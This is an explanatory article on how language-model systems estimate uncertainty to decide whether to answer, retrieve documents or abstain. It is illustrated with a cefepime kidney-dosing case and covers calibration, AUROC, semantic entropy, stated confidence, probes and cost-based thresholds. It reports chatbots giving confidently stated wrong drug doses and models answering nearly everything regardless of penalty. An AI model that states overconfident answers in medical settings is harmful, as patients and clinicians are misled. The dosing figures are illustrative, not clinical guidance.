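# When a language model should answer, look things up or decline: uncertainty signals in high-stakes use

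## The three choices and the terms needed to judge them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to text. Chatbots, search assistants and clinical tools built on such models all have the same three options when they receive a question. They can answer from the model's training alone, which is called a closed-book answer. They can fetch documents and give them to the model along with the question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Or they can abstain, which means declining to answer because the answer may be wrong or the question has no answer (refusing a harmful request is a separate matter). To choose between these options, a system needs a confidence score, which is any number meant to rise with the chance that an answer is correct; uncertainty is the opposite of confidence.

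One example is deciding how much cefepime, a common antibiotic, to give a 25-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has acute kidney injury. She has passed no urine for 24 hours, and her blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, has doubled in a day to 3.0 mg/dL. Too little cefepime leaves the infection untreated, but too much can cause a prolonged seizure without convulsions. The US drug regulator (FDA, 2012) warned of this danger in kidney patients who received unadjusted doses.

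Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, put this case and two harder ones about children to six freely available chatbots in the summer of 2025. Agreement with the dosing literature averaged 63%, ranging from 28% for Google's Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians. When an investigator repeated a prompt to the same chatbot, the daily dose sometimes changed by as much as 1000%. The study used only three cases, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested, but the first case still shows how answering, looking things up and declining can each go wrong.

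A closed-book answer would give a dose and a short justification, and the dose could be plausible but wrong. A system that retrieves first might find the label for Pfizer's *MAXIPIME*, a brand of cefepime. The label bases the dose on creatinine clearance, the rate at which the kidneys clean the blood, and includes a formula for estimating it. For this woman the formula gives about 27 mL per minute. But the formula assumes a stable creatinine level, and hers has just doubled. She is also producing no urine, so her true clearance is probably far lower. A system could therefore retrieve the right document, do the arithmetic correctly and still recommend too much. Abstaining avoids giving a wrong dose, but the patient still needs an antibiotic and somebody has to find the dose elsewhere. One of the six chatbots, Claude, sometimes declined, and Hambrick and colleagues scored a missing recommendation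 the same as a wrong one.

### How a model produces an answer, and what retrieval adds

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the question and whatever it has written so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question about a drug dose can produce different answers. No step in this loop checks whether the finished claim is true. Developers also train the model further on human ratings, and Hambrick and colleagues point out that this stage favours fluency and apparent helpfulness over correct numbers.

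One answer in their study shows how little the wording reveals about whether an answer is correct. The question concerned a 10 kg toddler on a blood-filtering machine. The model correctly converted the machine's clearance to about 1,390 mL per hour and applied standard equations, then recommended 320 to 400 mg of the antibiotic meropenem a day. The answer would have looked sound to a hurried reader, but the literature supports 800 to 1,200 mg a day.

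Consistent answers aren't necessarily correct either. In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) scored 1,600 answers that four chatbots gave in 2024 about the medication of 100 elderly patients. Overall scores barely changed between two rounds eight days apart. Average scores can stay stable even when individual doses change, so this doesn't contradict the swings in *User Beware*. But three of the four chatbots gave worse answers for patients with worse kidney function, for whom a correct adjustment matters most.

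RAG addresses the problem by giving the model relevant text. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each passage and each question into a list of numbers, so that a search program could find the passages closest to the question. The model computed the probability of an answer given each of these passages, and the system added up the probabilities, weighted by the search program's relevance ratings. On a standard set of factual questions, this gave 44.5% exact matches, against 36.6% for the best closed-book model in the comparison, which was many times larger. Engineers could update the system's knowledge by swapping the passages, and readers could inspect them.

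But retrieval can also make an answer worse. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) wrote 14,000 questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure and used them to compare a version of GPT-3 with and without one retrieved paragraph. Retrieval turned a wrong answer into a right one on 17% of questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 10%. The paragraph contained the correct answer for 88% of the questions where retrieval helped and only 14% of those where it hurt. Retrieval benefit, the change in answer quality that retrieval causes on a given question, can therefore be negative.

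They therefore retrieved a paragraph only when the subject's Wikipedia page views fell below a threshold, which they tuned for each type of fact on a separate set of questions. The best version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best policy that treated all questions alike. Those figures are out of date because today's models know far more, and popularity is a property of the question rather than a measure of the model's own uncertainty. On 49% of the questions, GPT-3 was wrong both with and without the retrieved paragraph, and the system had no way to abstain.

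### Calibration and ranking quality

Any rule for choosing among the three options is only as good as the score behind it, and a score can be good in two quite different ways. It is calibrated if its values match how often the answers are right, so that of all answers with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, an evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, counting larger bins more heavily:

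ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model attaches 90% confidence to 100 answers and 60 of them are right. All 100 fall in one bin, so the ECE is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. Add another 100 answers at 70% confidence, of which 70 are right, and the ECE over all 200 drops to 0.15, although the first 100 are as overconfident as before. The ECE also depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that this choice can change which of several methods ranks best.

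A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence scores can't help a doctor find the ten wrong doses in a hundred. Verbal expressions of uncertainty had a similar problem in the dosing study. Claude acknowledged uncertainty in all 18 of its responses and ChatGPT in none, so readers couldn't tell which doses were wrong from whether a response acknowledged uncertainty.

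A score also needs ranking quality, which is how well it places correct answers above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure this by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half a win. A perfect ranking gets 1, while coin-flipping and the constant 90% both get 0.5.

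A model can also separate right answers from wrong ones well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it is right on 60 of 100 questions and gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, and a cut at 97% would catch every error, but the probabilities are far off, since none of the answers given 95% are right. Milder versions occur in practice. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports models with high calibration error despite strong separation of right from wrong. In a benchmark on high-stakes subjects, *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), the method with the best AUROC did not have the best ECE.

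The two faults differ in how easily engineers can fix them. With enough past answers of known correctness, an engineer can replace the 99% and 95% with the rates at which those answers were correct. This leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. No such mapping can make the constant 90% separate right answers from wrong ones, because every answer has the same score.

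Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that AUROC is less useful in deployment because it doesn't show whether confidence scores match actual accuracy. They checked nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, put ranking first because a system can't filter out its errors without distinguishing them from correct answers. Yona and colleagues seem right about the choice between answering, retrieving and abstaining, since that choice is made for each question and confidence that is correct only on average doesn't help with individual questions. Calibration matters when somebody has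 to set a threshold, the confidence below which the system does something other than answer directly. A 95% threshold is meaningful only if answers given with 95% confidence are correct about 95% of the time.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) show the difference in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They trained a small model to decide, before attempting a mathematics problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. After one kind of training, the model chose to solve 82.4% of the problems and was able to solve 81.8%. The two rates nearly match, but only 79.0% of the individual decisions were correct, fewer than the 81.8% that would have been correct if the model had always attempted the problem.

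High accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Across 15 models and 200 questions, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The timing of the score also matters. A score taken before the model answers takes little compute and could avoid a wasted attempt, but *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found such scores generally weaker than those taken afterwards. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores had an AUROC of 0.50 before answering and 0.79 after.

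### Coverage and selective risk

The idea of letting a machine decline is much older than language models. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject a case, with a threshold that depends on how bad errors and rejections are. El-Yaniv and Wiener's *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010) described the trade-off between coverage and selective risk, terms that researchers now apply to language models. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

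Here is an invented example with 100 questions, of which the model would get 75 right if it answered them all:

| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Selective risk | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25 | 25% | 0 |
| 50% confidence | 80% | 12 | 15% | 7 |
| 80% confidence | 50% | 3 | 6% | 28 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. At full coverage, selective risk equals the model's ordinary error rate. The better the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, the faster risk falls as coverage shrinks. If the score ranks answers no better than chance, the system discards the same proportion of right and wrong answers and the curve stays flat, however well calibrated the score is.

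The quantity in the last column of the table is easy to overlook and can be large. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. The system had to discard 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above. Published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. The exact losses come from a simulation and would change with a different spread of scores, but on these figures a system that relies on abstention alone has to accept either many errors or many needless refusals. Retrieval can help with some of the low-confidence questions, provided that a document can supply the missing information.

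### Gaps in knowledge and ambiguity in the question

Confidence can be low because the model lacks a fact (epistemic uncertainty) or because the question has more than one reasonable answer (aleatoric uncertainty). Suppose a user asks only for "the cefepime dose in kidney disease". For a creatinine clearance of 30 to 60 mL per minute, Pfizer's label gives anything from 500 mg to 4 g a day, depending on the normal dose for the infection. Retrieving the label would not tell a system which dose applies, so it needs to ask for the patient's creatinine clearance and the infection being treated.

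Lin and colleagues therefore pair ambiguity with a clarifying question, and a knowledge gap with retrieval or handing the matter to someone else. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstention for ambiguity, which makes sense when nobody is available to reply, but otherwise a clarifying question is an easy fix. The dosing study involves a knowledge gap that a search may not fill. There is little evidence on dosing for patients whose blood is filtered by a machine, so the model's ignorance partly reflects the state of medicine.

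In theory, we can separate the two sources of uncertainty by comparing many models that fit the training data equally well. The question is ambiguous if each model spreads its probability over several answers, whereas the data lack the needed information if each model is sure of a different answer. Total uncertainty is the sum of the average spread within the models and the disagreement between them. But a deployed system has only one model, so the disagreement term is always zero and missing knowledge looks like ambiguity. Lin and colleagues therefore warn that a single number is not enough to identify the right response. They also cite evidence that a model's internal activity reflects the distinction, since small classifiers can use that activity to separate questions with no answer from questions that a larger model could answer.

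## How a model's uncertainty is estimated

Engineers can get a confidence score from four sources: the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, the agreement among repeated answers to the same question, a number the model writes when asked how sure it is, and the model's internal activity as it processes an answer. The choice depends partly on access. A team can read everything a model computes if it runs the model on its own machines, but it often gets only text through a commercial interface.

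### Token probabilities

The cheapest score is the probability of the whole answer, the product of token probabilities that the model has already computed. Because a product of many fractions soon becomes tiny, researchers usually add up logarithms instead. Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, use the negative log-likelihood, which rises with uncertainty:

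NLL = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ is the probability of the second given the first, and so on up to p_L, where L is the answer's length in tokens.

This score penalises long answers. Ten tokens at 90% each have a joint probability of only 35%, so the answer they form ranks below a one-token answer at 60%. Length normalisation corrects this by taking the L-th root of the product:

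length-normalised confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

The long answer now scores 90% and the short one 60%. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared 80 models, using one minus this score as the token-based uncertainty.

Averaging, however, hides which token is uncertain. Suppose an answer to the cefepime question has ten tokens, nine at 99% and the one that carries the dose at 20%. The normalised confidence is still about 84%, and it would be the same if the dose had 99% and a harmless word such as "roughly" had 20%. In *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025) similarly object that one unusual word can pull down the score of an otherwise near-certain answer. They consider such scores poorly suited to answers of several sentences.

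Entropy uses the probabilities of all the possible next tokens, including those the model didn't pick:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero if one token has all the probability and 0.69 nats if two tokens have half each. To estimate entropy for whole answers, Tomani and colleagues sampled several answers and averaged their negative log-likelihoods. This estimate is called predictive entropy.

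All these scores measure certainty about wording. "1 g every 24 hours" and "1,000 mg once a day" are the same dose, but the model divides its probability between them. If each sentence had a probability of 40%, the score would show 40% confidence even though the model had put 80% on that dose. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes this as confusing uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing. Even a correct total for the dose would only reflect what the model learned from its training text, which may be wrong.

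One way to avoid the wording problem is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True", a score called P(True). *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) distinguishes P(True) from the probability of the answer itself and from a confidence that the model writes out. P(True) requires a second, short run of the model, whereas the other token scores need almost no computation beyond generating the answer.

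These scores rank answers much better for some models and tasks than for others. On trivia questions, Tomani and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.61 for Llama 2's negative log-likelihood before the model was trained on human ratings and 0.80 afterwards. That training made the model more confident and its answers less varied, but the score still separated right answers from wrong ones. On school mathematics problems, the score did little better than chance.

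### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

A single answer also gives little idea of how the model would do on a second try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared single and repeated tries on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every try at all four variants.

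Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a 3% chance of failure on each try means an 11% chance of at least one failure in four. The benchmark also exaggerates the problem for ordinary use, because its designers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, and because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But with four tries allowed, the top five models reached 100%. They could solve these problems, but not reliably, and repeating a question can expose that kind of error.

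The simplest score based on repetition is the share of samples that agree. If seven of ten samples give the same answer, its confidence is 70%. This is easy for multiple-choice questions, where a program can compare letters, but harder for sentences that put one fact in several ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy for this purpose in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). It takes three steps:

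1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A separate model checks whether one answer implies another, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups instead of over tokens.

*HalluScan* (2026) uses the version that only counts answers. If p_k is the share of samples in group k, then:

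semantic entropy = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Suppose that of ten answers to the dosing question, seven recommend 1 g a day in various wordings, two recommend 2 g and one recommends 500 mg. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats. Ten different doses would give the maximum of 2.30 nats. If all ten answers recommend 4 g and that dose is wrong, they form one group with a share of 1, and the semantic entropy is 0 nats. It would also be 0 if all ten were correct, so semantic entropy can't reveal the error, even with more samples.

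The semantic entropy of 0.80 nats also describes the question as a whole, so it would be the same if the system displayed the lone recommendation of 500 mg instead of the majority answer. Tao and colleagues left the method out of their comparison partly for this reason. A system that needs a score for one answer can use the share of samples in that answer's group, which is 10% for 500 mg and 70% for the majority answer.

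The original version weights each group by the probabilities of its answers, but counting the answers works nearly as well. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports that, for an older open model, Falcon-7B-Instruct, the weighted version had an AUROC of 0.791 on trivia and 0.831 on biomedical questions, compared with 0.779 and 0.828 for counting. Counting did slightly better on arithmetic word problems. Sampling can therefore still be used when an interface returns only text, without probabilities.

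The grouping step can fail too, because the checking model has to recognise "1 g every 24 hours" and "1,000 mg once a day" as the same dose, and "1 g every 12 hours" as a different one. Some methods skip this yes-or-no check and turn each answer into a list of numbers, then measure how close the lists are. Wang and Zhang (2026) describe both approaches in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. Measures of general similarity may well miss a one-digit difference that changes the prescribed dose.

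Sampling also takes a lot of computation. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on models that read images as well as text, semantic entropy with five samples took 6 times as much computation as a single answer, and 11 times as much with ten samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a statistical method meant to estimate the spread of meanings with less computation.

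Sampling several answers can help when the model's errors vary between samples. Tomani and colleagues used semantic entropy to discard the most uncertain 5% of a Llama 2 model's trivia answers, which raised accuracy from 84.4% to 86.0%. Discarding 25% raised it to 92.6%.

### Confident errors and errors that every sample repeats

Real models also repeat the same wrong answer, as in the example of the ten identical doses. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly and sampled 15 more answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all the answers had the same meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Larger models therefore had a larger share of errors that sampling cannot detect.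 The models date from 2024, so the exact shares will have changed.

Semantic entropy ranked answers well when the errors were inconsistent, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. On self-consistent errors it scored 0.36 to 0.54, which is close to chance and often worse. This result is less worrying than the trend with model size, because the test almost guarantees it. Errors chosen for their agreement have hardly any entropy, while some correct answers have more.

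A model can repeat an error without having learned something false. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, which they took as evidence that it knew the fact. They then asked the same questions after a different introduction. In one version, a child asked for help with a school project. In the other, two students were preparing for a test, and the text contained small spelling mistakes.

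Some of the answers changed from right to wrong, and many of the wrong ones had high confidence. Simhi and colleagues set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, but between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as confident. This was true whether they measured confidence by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely tokens or semantic entropy. The confident errors also recurred across the two introductions more often than chance would explain. For one Mistral model on trivia, the sets of confident errors under each introduction overlapped by 28%, against about 5% for random sets of errors of the same size.

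Instruction tuning increased Mistral's overconfidence in these errors. About 20% of them had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more in the base model, while about 20% had 0.9 or more in the instruction-tuned version.

These percentages don't measure how often confident errors occur in normal use, because the researchers wanted introductions that would provoke errors. The Alice and Bob text even includes advice to guess rather than leave a question blank. The study also tested no model larger than 27 billion parameters. But a request from a child is fairly ordinary, and the study gives a good reason to vary the wording of a question between samples, since repeating one prompt ten times tests the model only under that prompt. Wang and Zhang list several methods that reword the question as they sample.

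In long answers, one error can also make a model appear more certain of the next. The model continues from text that now includes the false claim, and a fluent continuation can be highly predictable. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked claims in long answers by Qwen3 models against the web. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run, and these later claims were nearly four times as common. Next-token entropy rose where a false claim began, then fell by half within a single token.

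Chakrabarti found that larger models made fewer false claims overall. On one benchmark, the share of supported claims rose from 37% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% in the largest. But in the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, compared with 1.71 times in the 8-billion-parameter model. A system that scores claims one at a time should therefore check the claims that follow a doubtful one, even if their own scores are good.

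### Stated confidence

The easiest way to get a confidence score from a closed model is to ask for one. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, told models to answer a question and then give their confidence as an integer from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes requesting the number separately, after the answer, and allowing nothing else in the reply. Other prompts have the model reason first or list several possible answers with a confidence for each.

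Wang and Zhang describe a format that adds the option "none of the above" and requires the probabilities to sum to 1. For a question about a capital city, the model might give Paris 0.62, London 0.18, Berlin 0.05 and "none of the above" 0.15. Naming the alternatives can reduce overconfidence because the model has to assign them some of the probability. All these formats need only text, and they add a few tokens or one request.

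When a model states its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, nothing in how it generates text makes "95" correspond to a 95% success rate. Dai and Wang tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. When the researchers raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the replies stayed bunched near the top, which suggests that the numbers are partly habit.

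A model's stated confidence can rank its answers well even when the numbers are too high. GPT-5.2 stated a confidence of 95% more often than any other value, but only 85% of those answers were correct. Its AUROC was still 0.88, because correct answers tended to get higher numbers than wrong ones. The AUROCs of all six models were between 0.74 and 0.88.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Its reported AUROC of 0.79 is hard to reconcile with an overall accuracy of 78%, which would make answers rated 100 hardly more reliable than the rest. In any case, having so many identical ratings limits their practical use, because a system must either accept all the answers rated 100, about one in five of which are wrong, or reject them all.

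A coarser confidence scale helps a little. Dai and Wang measured how much a model's confidence captured of the available information about whether its answers were correct, with 1 as the ideal score. Moving from a 0–100 scale to a 0–20 scale raised the score from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Small models do much worse at stating their confidence. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that six of seven models stated at least 95% confidence on over 87% of trials. Two of them never gave a low number in more than 500 trials. The task matters as well. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), where models had to find the right place on a screen, the average AUROC of stated confidence was 0.54 for specialised open models, 0.60 for general open models and 0.68 for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet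 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

An engineer can also estimate uncertainty from the model's wording. Tao and colleagues had a second model judge how uncertain each answer sounded, from expressions such as "probably" or "might". Across the 80 models, this gave better calibration and better ranking than either stated numbers or token probabilities. Some of the improvement was an artefact, because small models often did not follow the instructions and the judge rated those replies, many of which were wrong, as uncertain. Tomani and colleagues had earlier counted hedging words in Llama 2 answers and got an average AUROC of 0.53. They had not asked the models to express uncertainty, so a system that relies on hedges probably has to ask for them and have another model interpret them.

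### Probes on internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last hidden state, but the hidden states contain information that is missing from those probabilities. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from hidden states whether an answer is correct.

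Tan and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict whether a model's answer is right from the hidden state at the answer's last token. Their training data were the model's answers to questions with known solutions, each labelled right or wrong. They used a separate set of answers to find which layer worked best. Once trained, the probe produces a score from a single run of the model over the question and answer (a forward pass). The developer needs access to the model's internals, labelled answers and a new probe for each model.

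*Semantic Entropy Probes* trains the probe to predict semantic entropy instead. *SEReDeEP* (2025) notes that the system then no longer has to sample several responses for each new question. Training still requires samples, but not a list of correct answers. However, even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would give low uncertainty to a question for which the model gave the same wrong dose in all ten sampled responses.

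Probes can often help predict whether an answer is correct even when the model's stated confidence does not. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 for probes on small models, on the same questions where the models' stated confidence was near chance. It also cites evidence that a model's hidden states represent its chance of being right and the confidence it will state along unrelated directions. That would explain why stated confidence may not reflect useful information the model contains.

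Huang and colleagues used activations in a working system at Capital One, a US bank. Customer support staff ask the system questions, and it retrieves passages from about 8,500 internal documents before Llama 3.1 8B writes an answer. Specialists reviewed a sample of the answers for correctness, completeness and support in the retrieved text. The confidence model reads the activations for every token of the answer in order, because a network that ignored the order did not work well enough.

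Its AUROC was 0.772. A score based on token probabilities reached 0.663, and Vectara's commercial hallucination checker reached 0.590, or 0.634 after further training on the bank's data. Part of the advantage came from an extra term in the training objective that pulls average confidence towards average accuracy; without it, the AUROC was 0.741.

When the system displayed every answer, 90% were correct. With a threshold of 0.5, it withheld 29.9% of answers, and 95% of the remainder were correct. Out of 1,000 answers, this filter would withhold about 300, of which roughly 240 would have been correct. A threshold of 0.1 seems a better trade-off, as it withheld only 14.4% of answers and 94% of the remainder were correct.

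The confidence model didn't need all of Llama's 32 layers. Using activations from layer 16, it reached 97% precision with 31.3% of answers withheld, and the average time to compute a score fell from 206 to 127 milliseconds. But the method requires running the model again after it has written the answer. The results also come from one company's documents, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the bank can't release the data.

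Anyone without thousands of labelled answers in their own subject may need to use a probe trained on another. Tan and colleagues trained probes on trivia and tested them on science questions, and vice versa. The probes detected inconsistent errors almost as well on the new subject, but for self-consistent errors, AUROCs fell from 0.75–0.86 on the training subject to 0.69–0.79 on the other. Both sets consist of short factual questions, so performance could fall much more when a probe trained on trivia is used for drug dosing.

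### How the signals compare, and what a closed interface leaves

Tan and colleagues offer the most direct comparison, because they ran token probabilities, P(True), semantic entropy and probes on the same answers. Stated numbers were not in their test. The ranges below cover four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and both sets of questions:

| Signal | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
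|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, new question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, familiar question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe plus a second model, familiar question set | 0.81–0.93 for self-consistent errors; 0.89–0.98 for inconsistent ones | see left |

When no labelled answers are available, semantic entropy is the best of these signals for detecting errors that vary between sampled answers, but the worst for detecting errors that the model repeats each time. Probes, which are trained on labelled answers, are the most reliable for both kinds of error.

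The method in the last row relies on the finding that different models often don't share the same self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the answer, trained a probe on that model's hidden states and combined the two models' scores. A larger second model from a different family helped most. But if a larger model is available to check answers, it may be simpler to have it answer the question itself, so that option is worth testing too.

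Other comparisons give conflicting rankings. On models that interpret images, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* found that the best AUROCs came from token-level scores, which also take far less computation than sampling. On models that interpret sound, *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) found that semantic entropy and P(True) generally beat token-level scores, though the ranking was less stable on tests of trustworthiness. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only text, on four models and four sets of questions, and no method was best in every case. Methods that combined several signals or had the model compare candidate answers did well under most conditions. For open-ended questions, collecting the model's stated confidence over several samples also worked well.

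An engineer's access to the model often determines which method they can use, before accuracy is considered. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that commercial interfaces return token probabilities less and less consistently, and that in several model families the newest release doesn't provide them. Without token probabilities, an engineer can't use sequence probability, token entropy or P(True) in its usual form. Probes on the answering model are also unavailable. The engineer can still use stated confidence, hedging language and the counting version of semantic entropy.

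A second model can also judge from an answer's text whether it is likely to be wrong. In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, on self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on a separate model with only 3 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.83 for a probe on the answering model itself. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained an external model on the responses of seven language models. It uses one forward pass per score and reached an AUROC of 0.862 on new responses from those seven. It also worked to some degree on 13 models not seen in training. Such a scorer has no access to the answering model's own uncertainty. It learns which kinds of answers tend to be wrong, so a hospital or law firm would have to test it on questions from its own work before relying on it.

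## Turning an uncertainty score into a decision

How confident a system should be before it answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A 70% chance of being right is plenty for a pub quiz but far too low for a drug dose. One way to choose a threshold is to assign a numerical value to each possible outcome.

### A threshold from the cost of a wrong answer

Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong answer cost c, and abstaining be worth 0. If the chance of being right is p, then:

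value of answering = p − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero when p exceeds the threshold c/(1 + c). If the harm from a wrong answer is half the benefit of a right one, the system should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 33%. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%.

The formula only works if p is a real probability, and a model's stated confidence often isn't. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) asked a model for its confidence on PopQA, Mallen and colleagues' set of questions on famous and obscure subjects. The stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.618. Replacing each stated value with the model's usual accuracy at that confidence level, measured on separate questions, cut the error to 0.029.

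Models don't apply the threshold by themselves. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100, and let them abstain. The models answered nearly everything whatever the penalty. The researchers then applied the threshold c/(1 + c) themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, this raised the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. For example, GPT-5-mini's score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

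But all ten scores were still below zero, so a system that abstained on every question would have done better. The models' calibration errors on this test ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, and the right threshold can't make up for confidence this poorly calibrated.

Another option is to train the model to make the choice itself. In the mathematics test by Yang and colleagues, a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions, chose correctly 87.8% of the time between solving a problem and passing it on, up from 79.0% with the training described earlier. But the rewards treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so a hospital that wanted a stricter rule would probably have to train the model again, whereas with a separate score it would only have to change the threshold.

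### Adding retrieval to the choice

Retrieval costs something too, in computing and waiting time. Call this cost k, let s be the chance that the search finds useful text, and let q be the chance of a right answer once it has. If the system abstains after a failed search, then:

value of retrieving = s × [q − (1 − q) × c] − k

Suppose the closed-book answer has a 70% chance of being right, a successful search raises this to 97%, and searching costs 0.3. The best action then depends on the cost of an error and on the chance that the search succeeds:

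| Cost of a wrong answer | Chance that the search succeeds | Value of answering | Value of retrieving | Value of abstaining | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 80% | −2.0 | 0.26 | 0 | Retrieve |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0 | Answer |
| 9 | 20% | −2.0 | −0.16 | 0 | Abstain |

In the first row, an answer after a successful search is worth 0.97 − 0.03 × 9 = 0.70. The search succeeds 80% of the time, which reduces the value to 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, and subtracting 0.30 for the search itself leaves 0.26.

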